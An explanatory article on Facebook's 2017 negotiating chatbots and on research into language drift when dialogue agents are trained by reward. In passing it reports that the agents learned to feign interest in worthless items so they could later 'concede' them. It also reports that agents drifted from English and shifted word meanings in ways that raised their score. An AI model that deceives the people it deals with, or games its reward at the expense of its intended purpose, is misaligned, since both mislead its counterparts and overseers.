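# When negotiating chatbots stop using normal English: malfunction, shorthand or threat?

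## What did the Facebook negotiating chatbots do?

In June 2017 Facebook AI Research published an experiment on chatbots that negotiate. Two programs exchanged typed messages about how to divide a few books, hats and balls, and each tried to get the items that were worth most to it. The researchers wanted programs that could bargain with people in English, and they eventually built some. In some early training runs, however, the programs drifted from normal English. In the best-known transcript, one program, called Bob, wrote "i can i i everything else" and then a row of full stops. Its partner, Alice, replied "balls have zero to me to me to me", repeating "to me" until it had appeared eight times. Bob's next message was "you i everything else".

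People have read these lines in three ways. Some saw a malfunction, and The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) reported that the researchers had found and fixed a software bug. Others saw a working shorthand, and Kahn (2026) still describes the lines that way in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*. Many headline writers saw a warning that machines had begun to talk in a way people could not follow.

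Much turns on how the programs learned to write and on what earned them points, so the experiment itself comes first.

### The bargaining task

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, set up a game for two players. Both see the same pile of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has a private list of what each type of item is worth. The lists differ, but the whole pile always adds up to 10 points for each player. Every item is worth something to at least one player, and some items are worth something to both, so they can't both score 10. Each player has to guess at the other's list from what the other asks for.

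The players take turns writing messages until one marks the deal as done. Each player then separately records who gets what. If the records conflict, both score zero. They also score zero if they give up, which they can do after ten turns.

In one of the human dialogues that Lewis and colleagues print, two players divided three books, two hats and a ball. Each book was worth 1 point to the first player, each hat 3 and the ball 1. For the second player, each book was worth 2, each hat 1 and the ball 2. The first player asked for the books and hats and offered the ball. The second wanted a book as well, and the first agreed. The first player ended up with two books and both hats, worth 8 points, and the second with a book and the ball, worth 4. Although uneven, the deal was what economists call Pareto optimal, because no other split would have given one player more without giving the other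 less. The researchers used the share of Pareto-optimal deals as one of their measures of good bargaining.

The researchers collected training examples by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 15 cents a dialogue plus a 5-cent bonus for a maximal score. This produced 5,808 dialogues between people, covering 2,236 combinations of items and values. The dialogues were short, averaging 6.6 turns of 7.6 words each. About 80% ended in agreement, and the average score was 6.0. The researchers kept 252 of the combinations out of training so that they could test the finished programs on new ones.

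### Two stages of training

Training began with supervised learning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, here conversations between people. The model was a recurrent neural network, which reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary as a list of numbers. It had four parts. One read the item counts and values, one read and wrote the dialogue, and two went over the finished dialogue forwards and backwards to work out what deal to record. The part that handled the dialogue kept its summary in just 128 numbers, which is tiny by later standards. The model started from scratch, so it learned all its English from people haggling over books, hats and balls. The researchers also replaced any word that occurred fewer than 20 times with a marker for "unknown", so the model never learned the rarer words in those conversations.

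At each step, the network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, based on the words so far and the agent's own values. Supervised learning adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the words people wrote more probable. The researchers used each human dialogue twice, once from each player's side. To produce a message, the program draws words one at a time from these probabilities, which the researchers adjusted to make likely words even likelier.

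The resulting program wrote fluent English but negotiated badly. When it talked to a copy of itself, 76% of its messages appeared word for word in the training data, and most of the new ones were good English too. But it agreed to almost anything, because it was trained to imitate people rather than to get a good deal. Lewis's slides for a talk about the project, *Deal of No Deal?*, give the example of a program that cheerfully accepts when its partner claims everything.

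So the researchers added reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and receives a score, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to a higher score. The score, called the reward, was the value of the deal to the agent, from 0 to 10. The agent practised against a copy of itself or a similar model, a method called self-play, because thousands of conversations with people would have been slow and expensive.

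The arithmetic is simple enough to set out. Suppose a dialogue ends in a deal worth r points to the agent, and its average over the conversations so far is μ. For a word at position t in a dialogue of length T, the strength of the adjustment is

γ^(T−t) × (r − μ), with γ = 0.95.

If the deal was better than average, the number is positive and every word the agent wrote becomes more likely in similar circumstances. A worse-than-average deal makes those words less likely. The factor γ gives more weight to words near the end, on the assumption that they affected the outcome more. A word twenty places before the end gets about 36% of the full adjustment.

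The researchers made two further choices in this stage to keep the agent's English intact. The agent practiced with the imitation model from the supervised stage, which the researchers froze so that only the agent learned. After every four reinforcement learning updates, they also made a supervised update on the human dialogues. The stage used 4,086 simulated conversations.

The researchers also gave some agents a way to plan, separate from their training. Before each turn, these agents drafted ten possible messages, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the message with the best average result. Lewis and colleagues call these simulations rollouts, and Facebook described them in its blog post about the work as the researchers' key technical innovation.

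### How well the agents bargained

The team compared four versions of the chatbot: imitation only, imitation plus reinforcement learning, imitation plus rollouts, and all three together. Each version negotiated with the imitation-only model and with people on Mechanical Turk. The table lists the agent's average score first and its partner's second, counting failed negotiations as zero.

| Version | Score against the imitation model | Deals reached | Score against people | Deals reached |
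|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

The version with both additions scored nearly twice as many points as the imitation model and reached a deal with it in more than nine out of ten negotiations.

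Results against people were more mixed than the headline claim that the agents held their own. The version with both reinforcement learning and rollouts outscored its human partners, 4.6 to 4.2 on average. When it reached a deal, it averaged 8.0 points to their 7.1. But it reached a deal only 57.2% of the time, compared with 76.5% for plain imitation, so its overall average was no better than the 4.7 earned by the imitation model, which gave in easily. Reinforcement learning without rollouts earned slightly less than imitation, though its partners' scores fell by more.

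Lewis and colleagues attributed the failed deals to hard bargaining. Conversations with people averaged 7.2 turns for the strongest version, compared with 5.3 for the imitation model, and the trained agents tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. The imitation model eventually gave in to this, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing. In one conversation in Lewis's slides, an agent said four times in a row that it would take the balls and the hat, while the person asked whether it was reading the messages at all. Without being programmed to, some agents also feigned interest in an item that was worth nothing to them so that they could "concede" it later.

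All of this took place in readable English. The researchers had told the workers they were dealing with other people, and few appeared to notice otherwise. The agents' language had still changed a little. Perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts real human messages, rose from 5.47 for the imitation model to 5.86 after reinforcement learning. The researchers note that such a rise may come from different bargaining choices as well as from worse English. The shift was small, and it occurred in the agent trained with a frozen partner and regular exposure to human dialogue.

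### The run that left English

The lines about balls came from a different set-up, which *Deal or No Deal?* mentions only to explain why Lewis and colleagues kept the practice partner's parameters fixed. They write that "updating the parameters of both agents led to divergence from human language". They publish no transcript or measurements from the run, such as the number of deals, the scores, the perplexity or the number of conversations before the wording changed. Facebook's blog post repeats the remark and adds a phrase that isn't in the paper, "as the agents developed their own language for negotiating". This is an interpretation that can't be checked against the published data.

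The transcript reached the public through The Atlantic. Its writer Adrienne LaFrance had spotted the remark within days, and by 16 June Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) was quoting her article on "a buried line" in the Facebook report. Her readers wanted to know what the language looked like, so she published the full twelve lines, six from each agent, in a second article. Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me to* dates that article to 20 June, and it survives in a reprint, Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like*. Four of Alice's messages begin "balls have zero" (once with the numeral) and two begin "balls have a ball", and all six then repeat "to me". Bob's vary more, mainly in how many times "i" occurs, and one contains only a single "i" and full stops.

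LaFrance remarked that the two seemed to be getting nowhere, but a spokesperson for the lab told her that conversations like this one sometimes ended in successful deals. This matters a good deal for the shorthand reading, but the claim is secondhand and we don't know how often such deals happened. The spokesperson also told her that other adjustments had produced agents with readable English but bad strategies.

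Lewis's slides, hosted by Stanford's language-processing group, confirm that the exchange is genuine. The section on reinforcement learning shows seven of the lines, without the names Bob and Alice. In the next example, two agents using normal English each insist that the other take two hats, and neither gives way. This may be the kind of bad strategy that the spokesperson meant. Lewis then lists the two remedies, which are to fix one model and to interleave supervised updates.

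Neither version includes the items on the table, the agents' private values or any deal they recorded at the end. Without these, nobody can check whether balls were worth nothing to Alice when she said "balls have zero", or whether Bob got "everything else". The wording also varies slightly between sources. In the slides, one string of "to me" is longer than in The Atlantic's version and another is shorter. The magazine article that made the exchange famous a few weeks later printed Bob's opening as "I can can I I everything else", with a second "can" that The Atlantic's version lacks. These differences matter mainly to anyone looking for meaning in the number of repetitions.

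Mark Liberman, a University of Pennsylvania linguist whom LaFrance consulted, posted his full answers on Language Log. He saw no harm in calling what the bots were doing "language", since people also speak of machine language. He doubted that it had anything like the words, phrases and sentences of a human language, but noted that there was too little information to tell.

### How a changed setting became a shutdown

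Facebook released its blog post, paper and code on 14 June 2017. *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017), a news report from the same day, credits the post to Mike Lewis and Dhruv Batra and presents the work as a step towards better digital assistants. The two Atlantic articles followed within a week.

A month later, on 14 July, the design site of the business magazine Fast Company asked in a headline whether people should stop AI from inventing languages they cannot understand. The article drew on interviews with both researchers, and the American fact-checking site Snopes quotes it at length. Batra explained in the article that the agents had received no reward for sticking to English, and he compared the result to the shorthands that groups of people develop. The article was calm in tone, but it wrongly called the set-up a "generative adversarial network", an error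 that others copied. In that technique, one network produces imitations and another tries to detect them.

The subject then became part of a public quarrel between Elon Musk and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, over the dangers of AI. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, reconstructed the order of events. On 15 July Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation. On 24 July Zuckerberg called talk of doomsday "pretty irresponsible", and the next day Musk replied that Zuckerberg's knowledge of AI was limited. On 29 July the website Inquisitr took the strange dialogue from the Fast Company piece and tied it to the film *The Terminator*. Tech Times linked to Inquisitr on 30 July, the news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and much of the Indian press ran the agency's version.

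By 1 August, news outlets were widely reporting a shutdown. The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) reported that Facebook had abandoned the experiment. The Telegraph reported that the company had shut down robots, and the technology site BGR claimed, in a headline that Quartz singled out, that Facebook's engineers had panicked and pulled the plug.

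Batra responded in a Facebook post, which The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* reproduces with the date 31 July. He had come back from a conference to find his feed full of doomsday articles. Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017) quotes him calling the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". He wrote that researchers look at what a reward function has produced and change the parameters of an experiment all the time, and that if this counts as shutting down AI, every AI researcher does it whenever they kill a job on a machine.

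Lewis gave the most exact account, telling Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." In some initial experiments, the team had rewarded the agents only for reaching their goal, and after thousands of conversations with each other the agents used words in ways that people would not. The team wanted bots that could talk to people, so it stopped those experiments and used additional techniques to keep the bots to English. A Facebook spokesperson said much the same to Rash (2017), in *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, and added that the system was experimental, not production software.

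The headlines were partly right, since the researchers did stop some training runs. Even Gizmodo, in an article written to calm people down, said that Facebook had shut down the conversation. Mark Wilson, who wrote the Fast Company piece, told BOOM he understood that the researchers had reprogrammed the bots, and wondered whether that involved shutting them down for a moment. The headlines were wrong about the motive and about the research ending. Lewis and his co-authors published the paper that September at EMNLP, a language processing conference held in Copenhagen.

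The dates alone rule out the more dramatic versions of the story. The paper of 14 June already describes the frozen partner and the supervised updates, so the researchers had stopped whatever they stopped before Musk spoke to the governors and at least six weeks before newspapers reported an emergency. The IANS story cannot be right that the incident came a few days after the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg.

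Lewis told Snopes that in later experiments the team rewarded the agents for using English correctly, and many accounts have repeated that the team fixed the problem by adding such a reward. In the published method, however, the reward is still only the value of the deal. The agents kept using English because they negotiated with a partner that could not change and because they regularly went back to imitating people.

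## Why does training for good deals pull agents away from English?

Facebook's reward depended only on the final deal, so agents earned the same score for a given deal whether they had bargained in good English or in strings of repeated words. Reinforcement learning also changed the parameters that produced the agents' English.

Researchers call the result language drift, the movement of a trained model's output away from the human language it first learned. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups studied it in small dialogue models, most of them recurrent networks like Facebook's. They used games that let them measure the language and the success rate separately.

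### What the training update strengthens

Lewis and colleagues trained their agent with REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its next action, which here means its next word. The gradient is the direction in which to change the network's parameters so that the expected reward rises fastest:

∇L = Σ E[ R(xₜ) × ∇ log p(xₜ | x₀ … xₜ₋₁, g) ]

Here xₜ is the word at position t, and the sum Σ runs over the words the agent itself wrote. The agent's goals, g, are the item counts and its private values. The word's probability given g and the dialogue so far is p, and ∇ log p is the change in parameters that would raise it. E is an average over simulated conversations, and R(xₜ) is the weight explained earlier, γ^(T−t) × (r − μ).

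Imitation and reinforcement learning both use the gradient ∇ log p. Imitation applies it to words that people wrote and always raises their probability. Reinforcement learning applies it to words the agent produced, and raises or lowers their probability by an amount that depends on the deal. A phrase that no person would write therefore becomes more likely if it occurs in a dialogue that ends in a good deal.

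If an agent writes "i want the hats to me to me" and gets a good deal, later words receive more of the credit. The last four words added nothing, yet "hats", the one word that named the items, receives only 81% of the credit that goes to the final "me".

Wording that has no effect on the deal turns up in bad deals as often as in good ones, so over enough conversations the pushes on it should cancel on average. But single updates still shift the probabilities by chance, and the formula has no term that pulls them back towards English. Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), who worked with the same bargaining data in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, note that the agent chooses from its entire vocabulary at every word, and that a long dialogue can run to hundreds of words. It is then hard to tell from one score at the end which words mattered. The human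 dialogues in Facebook's data averaged only about 50 words, so the problem was milder there but didn't disappear.

### Why two learners can swap meanings for free

Agents can change what their words mean without affecting their reward. Suppose two agents are dividing one book, two hats and three balls. The first agent values each hat at 3 points and every other item at 1. Its partner values the book at 4, each ball at 2 and the hats at 0. The first agent writes "i want the hats", the partner accepts, and both record two hats for the first agent and the rest for the partner. They score 6 and 10 respectively.

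If both agents swap the meanings of "hat" and "ball", the first agent writes "i want the balls" and the partner takes this to mean the hats. Both record the same deal as before, so the scores are again 6 and 10. Since r hasn't changed, training strengthens the swapped words exactly as it would have strengthened the English ones.

This symmetry breaks if the partner is trained on human dialogues and then frozen. The partner takes "balls" in its usual sense and records three balls for the first agent, while the first agent records two hats for itself. Because the records conflict, both score zero. If the average so far was 5, the factor r − μ drops from +1 to −5, and training makes the first agent less likely to use the swapped words.

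An agent that swapped the words on its own would suffer the same penalty with a partner that was still learning, so the two have to change together. In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) worked out when this joint change happens in a very small game. Lewis is the Mike Lewis of the Facebook experiment. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends the message "push red" or "push blue". An executor reads the message and pushes a button. Red is correct for the triangle and blue for the square, and the reward depends on the shape and the button but not on the message.

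Let a be the probability that the instructor sends the message English calls for, and b the probability that the executor does what the message literally says. The pair succeeds if both follow English or if both reverse it:

P(success) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The gradient raises a when b is above one half and lowers a when b is below it, and a has the same effect on b. Jacob and colleagues proved that the pair settles on English if a + b starts above 1 and on the reversed code if it starts below 1.

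Suppose an executor follows the literal meaning of messages 60% of the time and an instructor picks the right message only 30% of the time. At first the instructor improves, because the executor mostly does what it is told. But most of the messages the executor receives are wrong, so it learns to follow them literally less often. It declines faster than the instructor improves, and falls below 50% while the instructor is also still below 50%. Both then move towards the reversed code, in which "push red" means blue, and end with a perfect score.

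This result implies that two agents that both start with good English should keep it. But the proof covers only agents with one adjustable number each, and a real network learns some words much better than others. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy game where messages list an object's properties. After the imitation stage, the correct word for one property was the most likely choice, but a different word gradually replaced it.

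### Drift in grammar, meaning and use

A swap of "hat" and "ball" would leave the grammar intact, whereas "balls have zero to me to me to me" plainly doesn't. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, proposed three terms for the ways in which an agent's language can depart from ours:

- Structural drift is a loss of fluency and grammar. The researchers measured it by how probable a message is according to a language model that has seen only ordinary text.
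- Semantic drift is a loss of literal meaning, so that the message no longer describes the thing it is about. The measure is the message's probability according to a model that also sees the picture in question.
- Pragmatic drift is a gap between the interpretation the speaker relies on and the one a person would give. As a rough measure, the researchers compared how well the trained partner and human partners understood the same speaker.

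The experiment used cartoon scenes with captions written by people. A speaker saw two pictures and had to describe one of them so that a listener could pick it out. Both scored +1 if the listener chose correctly and −1 if not. The researchers collected 400 choices from human listeners for each type of speaker.

On the harder pairs of pictures, when a speaker had only imitated human captions, its trained listener chose correctly 77% of the time and people 78%. A second speaker learned only from the reward and never saw any English. Its listener was right 98% of the time, but people were right only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. A third speaker, the closest to Facebook's case, first learned to write captions and then trained on the reward. Compared with the speaker that only imitated captions, this training raised the listener's accuracy to 82% but lowered people's to 62%.

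This speaker's drift was largely structural, with messages such as "it is camping camping [...] camping". The average log-probability of its messages was −442, compared with about −9 for the imitator. The researchers then added a penalty based on KL divergence, which measured how far the speaker's probability distribution over words was from the original imitator's. The log-probability rose to about −12, and people's success rose to 69%. A different speaker showed semantic drift, using "tree" for the ground and writing "the tent is in the tree".

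Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether pragmatic drift could occur in flawless English by restricting a speaker to captions that people had written for the picture it had to describe. Training could affect only which caption it chose. With this speaker, the trained listener scored 88% and people scored 92%. When training could also change the networks both agents used to process the pictures, the listener's score rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one case the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, so a person could only guess, but the listener chose correctly. The agents may have come to use the sentence for something narrower, such as a yellow hat, or for a difference in brightness that no person would think to mention. Readable English is therefore weak evidence that two agents mean what a human reader thinks they mean.

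### What drifted in the translation game

To measure drift word by word, researchers need to know what an agent should have said. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, solved this with a translation game in which one agent translates a French picture caption into English and a second translates that English into German. The reward depends on the probability the second agent assigns to the correct German caption. The researchers kept human English captions for the same pictures out of the training so they could compare the agents' English with them.

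Both agents began as ordinary translation models trained on transcripts of talks. The table gives BLEU scores, which count the words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one, so higher is better. The scores for each version of the joint training are averages over three runs.

| Training | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither agent trained further | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second agent trained further | 27.2 | 22.4 |
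| Both, on the reward alone | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, with image matching added | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Both, with a language model added | 23.6 | 27.7 |
| Both, with language model and image matching | 24.8 | 28.1 |

Training on the reward alone cut the English score by more than half, while the German improved. The loss was greatest for grammatical words. When the human English contained the word "to", the first agent produced it only 22% of the time if trained on the reward alone, compared with 62% for the version with both additions. The gap for nouns was much smaller, at 38% versus 43%. This fits the incentives, since the second agent needs the caption's content but can supply German grammar by itself.

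The messages also became repetitive. One caption about an old man in a black jacket turned into "a old teaching black watching on the table", followed by more repetitions of "table". Lee and colleagues note that the first agent had no explicit incentive to end a message, so it tended to keep repeating the same word. They had to cap each message at the length of the French original because the extra length would otherwise have distorted the scores.

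Even so, at least part of the strange wording conveyed meaning. The German version of that caption correctly contained "mann", although the English had no "man" in it. One trained agent wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human English had "child", and the second agent translated it as "kind", the German for child. Nothing in the training data linked the two words, so the agents must have settled on this use while playing.

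Lee and colleagues then tried two corrections. The first added a bonus to the reward for messages that a language model found probable. This restored most of the grammar but did less for the meaning, because the language model was not given the French caption. It would rate "democracy is a political system" as good English even if the agent needed to convey two elephants and a lion. In the caption about the old man, the agent trained with this bonus left out the colour of the jacket and added stray quotation marks at the end. Quotation marks are common in the text that language models learn from.

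The second correction added a score to the reward, from an image-matching model that rated how well each message fitted the picture the caption described. Used alone, this score barely improved the English, presumably because a jumble of the right nouns can still match a picture. Combined with the language model, it gave the best results on both measures, and the researchers found no more substitutions like "punk". The agents needed the pictures only during training.

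Of the jointly trained versions, the one whose English drifted least had the highest German score. This is evidence against the idea that the agents needed a new code to do well, although some of the gain may come from the extra information in the language model and the pictures. The agents did benefit from some change in the English, since the German score was only 22.4 when the first agent was frozen.

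### How researchers kept agents in English

Facebook's first safeguard was to keep the agent's training partner fixed. Lazaridou and colleagues tested the same idea by replacing the listener that learned alongside the speaker with a fixed one trained on human captions. The benefit was modest and uneven. People's success rate rose from 69% to 75% with the KL-penalised speaker and from 81% to 86% with another type, but fell from 71% to 68% with a third.

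A frozen partner only discourages wording that it responds to badly. It will penalize a swap of "hat" and "ball", but a few extra "to me"s may not change its response. Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2020), a team that included Facebook's Dhruv Batra, ran into this limit in *Dialog without Dialog Data*. Their questioner had to identify a target picture by questioning a frozen model that had learned to answer human questions. The questioner's English deteriorated anyway. The perplexity of its questions, which rises as they look less like human ones, went from 2.6 to 10.6 in the simplest version of the game and to 40.7 in a longer one. The frozen model also answered nonsensical questions, and the questioner could use those answers if they still depended on the picture.

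The second safeguard, returning regularly to imitation, acts on the wording directly. Lu and colleagues tested it in the translation game. They replaced the policy gradient with a method that passes the second agent's error back through the words to the first agent. English collapsed all the same, so the cause lies in what the reward leaves out and not in one particular algorithm. Their results, averaged over five runs, include three strengths of imitation:

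| Training of the first agent | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
| None, and the second agent also untrained | 29.4 | 15.7 |
| None, but the second agent trained | 29.4 | 22.0 |
| Reward alone | 14.5 | 27.1 |
| Reward with weak imitation (weight 0.1) | 19.2 | 27.4 |
| Reward with equal imitation (weight 1) | 29.7 | 27.4 |
| Reward with strong imitation (weight 5) | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.3 |

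With equal weights, imitation preserved the English without making the German worse. With a heavier weight, it began to crowd out the reward. A second paper by Lu, Singhal and colleagues, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), found that the protection did not last. English suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 training steps, just as the updates from imitation and from the reward began to pull the parameters in opposite directions. More imitation only postponed the collapse. The team suspected a mismatch, because the human examples came from talks while the game was about picture captions. Facebook's agents went back to human dialogues about the same books, hats and balls, so this conflict should have been weaker for them.

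Seeded iterated learning, the last row of the table, is inspired by theories of how human languages keep their structure as each generation learns from the one before. Training starts with a student, an agent that already knows English. A copy of the student becomes the teacher and trains on the reward, for 4,000 steps in the translation game. The teacher then translates a set of captions, and the student learns to imitate these translations for just 200 steps. After the second agent has adjusted to the student's wording, the cycle starts again with a new copy of the student.

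The short imitation phase matters most. In 200 steps, the student learns the teacher's regular habits more easily than its oddities, so it misses much of the new drift. Lu and colleagues checked this with a language model and found that the student's English was more probable than its teacher's after most rounds. In paired comparisons, 22 human judges preferred the method's English to the reward-only agent's almost nine times in ten. The results against the original translation model were less clear. The judges preferred the new method's English about 60% of the time when they could see the French caption, but preferred the original model's by a similar margin when they saw only the English. With so few comparisons, either result could have been chance. The second paper combines the two methods by having the teacher imitate human text while it trains on the reward, and this version avoided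 the late collapse.

Other groups preserved English by not using the reward to train the part of the network that produces words. Zhao and colleagues had their agent choose an abstract action for each turn, then used a separate component, not trained by reinforcement learning, to turn that action into a sentence. A bargaining agent then makes one choice per turn instead of one per word, which also makes it easier to work out what earned the reward. Similarly, Lazaridou and colleagues generated 20 captions with a frozen model and trained only the choice among them. People picked the right picture 86% of the time with their best version, compared with 78% for a model trained only by imitation.

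Jacob and colleagues instead gave the agents more than one job. In their small button game, they added a second task with the colours reversed, so that the triangle called for blue. Each task has its own instructor, but both instructors share one executor. Because the instructors start out identical, any bad habit they have is a mistake in one task and correct in the other, so at the start the two instructors' effects on the executor cancel out. If the executor begins by following the literal meaning more than half the time, each instructor learns to name the button it wants, which strengthens the literal meaning. The researchers proved that the reversed code can then never take over, however poorly the instructors begin. The pair that started at 30% and 60% would end up using English.

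They then tested the idea in MiniRTS, a computer strategy game in which an instructor gives orders such as "attack with dragon" and an executor controls the units. The instructor chose from 500 orders that people had written, so only the meanings could drift. Both agents first imitated human players and then trained on wins and losses, either in the original game alone or in three versions with different unit strengths.

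In the original game, the imitators won 30.3% of the time, the agents trained on that game alone won 65.7%, and those trained on three versions won 76.5%. The researchers then paired each executor with an instructor that had only imitated people and so still used words in their human sense. The single-game executor won 48.4% of the time and the three-version executor won 60.7%, but the latter had played three times as many games. With the same amount of practice, the single-game executor won 59.2%, so variety itself gave only a small advantage. The extra practice also raised its win rate in the original game with its own instructor to 86.9%.

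### Did drifting improve the score?

In the translation game, methods that prevent drift mostly didn't make agents worse at their task, which suggests that agents don't drift simply because it improves their score. Cogswell and colleagues compared a questioner that was free to drift with one whose word generator stayed frozen, in six versions of the picture game. The frozen version guessed more pictures correctly in five of them, for example 87% to 74% with two similar pictures and five questions. In the sixth, with nine everyday photographs and nine questions, the drifting questioner did better, 78% to 53%. When people answered the questions instead of the model, the frozen version was ahead, 69% to 45%.

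Other results also suggest that drift can improve performance on the task. When Lu and colleagues switched off seeded iterated learning partway through training, the English score dropped sharply and the German score kept rising. In MiniRTS, the word "swordman" shifted towards meaning a spearman. Spearmen are slightly stronger in that game, so an executor that misread the order tended to win more often. The wrong meaning therefore tended to earn more reward, whereas the swap of hats and balls doesn't affect the reward.

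Facebook's experiments don't show whether abandoning normal English helped its agents bargain. The agents held to English bargained well against the imitation model, but no scores are available for comparison from the run in which agents drifted.

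## Could the repetition have been a malfunction?

If the strange lines came from a malfunction, the agents may have gained nothing by writing them. But people who called the episode a bug meant different faults. The Register meant faulty code. The "mistake" in the Fast Company article was a reward that gave the agents no credit for using English. The lines also look like output from a text generator stuck in a loop, repeating "to me" because it has just written "to me". Any one of these claims could be true without the others, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

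### Was the code faulty?

The Register didn't describe the software bug it reported or give a source for the claim. Lewis and Batra didn't mention a programming error in their public statements, and the remedies in the published paper change the training procedure rather than fix faulty code.

The same article quotes Ryan Lowe, then a PhD student at McGill University and an intern at OpenAI, who called this sort of output a "very general phenomenon" among agents that learn together. If so, a defect in one company's program is an unlikely explanation. Other teams, using their own software, later saw similar drift in translation and picture games. A coding error in Facebook's early runs remains possible, but no published evidence points to one. The Register's line may be a garbled version of what Fast Company had reported two weeks earlier.

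### Was the reward a mistake?

Fast Company's article, as Snopes quotes it, says the researchers realised "they'd made a mistake in programming", and explains the mistake with Batra's remark about the missing reward for English. On this account, the program ran as written, and the researchers' error was in what they had told it to maximise. The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language* blurred this distinction by changing the phrase to a mistake in "the machines' programming", which sounds much more like broken software.

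Lewis's statement to Snopes independently supports the claim about the reward. Whether to call this a mistake depends on the bots' purpose. A set-up that let English decay was a poor design for bots meant to talk to people, but nothing had necessarily gone wrong if only the value of the deals mattered. Lewis described the result as "not important or particularly surprising".

The reward can't be the whole explanation, though, because the published agents had the same reward and kept to readable English. Lewis also wrote in his slides that reinforcement learning was "sensitive to hyperparameters", which are the settings researchers choose before training. In this experiment they included the size of each update, the discount of 0.95 and the number of reinforcement learning updates between supervised ones. When training is sensitive to these settings, a small change in one can produce a very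 different agent. This agrees with the Facebook spokesperson's remark that other adjustments gave readable English and bad strategies. Lewis doesn't say which settings mattered. His slide supports the idea that training was unstable, which an engineer might reasonably call a malfunction, but unstable training could still produce a useful code.

In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) wrote that reinforcement learning on words often leads to "degenerate solutions", meaning ungrammatical or repetitive messages. They worked partly with Facebook's bargaining game, whose dialogues use 2,719 different words. Instead of choosing individual words, their agent learned to choose among fewer than ten types of move, such as proposing or agreeing, along with details such as a price. A separate component then found a suitable sentence among those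 that people had written. Reinforcement learning on these moves did not cause the same breakdown.

Facebook's team reached a similar conclusion. In *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, Yarats and Lewis (2017) separated the meaning of a message from its wording and found that self-play could then improve an agent's decisions without making it drift from human language. Both results suggest that applying the reward to individual words caused the problem. They don't show what function the words served, because "degenerate" in this literature describes how text looks to a reader.

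### How a text generator gets stuck

In degenerate repetition, a text generator keeps repeating a word or phrase because each repetition makes the next more likely. This occurs without any reward, partner or negotiation.

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) measured repetition in GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI language model with 762 million parameters. They had the model continue 5,000 web page passages by up to 200 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with a phrase of at least two tokens that occurred three or more times in a row. By this definition, all six of Alice's messages are repetitive.

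The result depended heavily on how the program picked each word. When it always took the most probable one, 73.66% of the continuations ended in a loop. When it drew words at random according to the model's probabilities, only 0.22% did, close to the 0.28% for text written by people. A setting called temperature allows a choice between these two methods. At a temperature of 1, the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower values make likely words even more likely. Holtzman and colleagues found that repetition rose steeply at temperatures below 0.9, and Facebook's agents used 0.5.

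The researchers also found a feedback loop in which each repetition of a phrase made the phrase more probable. This happened with the great majority of phrases they tested, including random strings of words. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this effect in a model of similar size. They fed it the same sentence up to 100 times and tracked the probability of each word. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the words, and the probabilities kept climbing with further copies until they levelled off. The effect was strongest for sentences to which the model already gave a high probability, but it also appeared in strings of random words. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model learns an easy shortcut, which is to copy the word that followed the same phrase earlier in the text. If "I love" was followed by "oranges" once, the model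 would predict "oranges" the next time "I love" appears.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) lists explanations based on the training objective, the way models represent words internally, self-reinforcement and the method of picking words, and concludes that the main cause is increasingly hard to identify. The method of picking words can't be the whole cause, because *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) reports that models also predict too many repeats when they guess only the next word.

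The problem returned with reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested several open models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest, and every model looped at low temperature. In one family, the smallest model looped in 76% of its responses and the largest in 37%.

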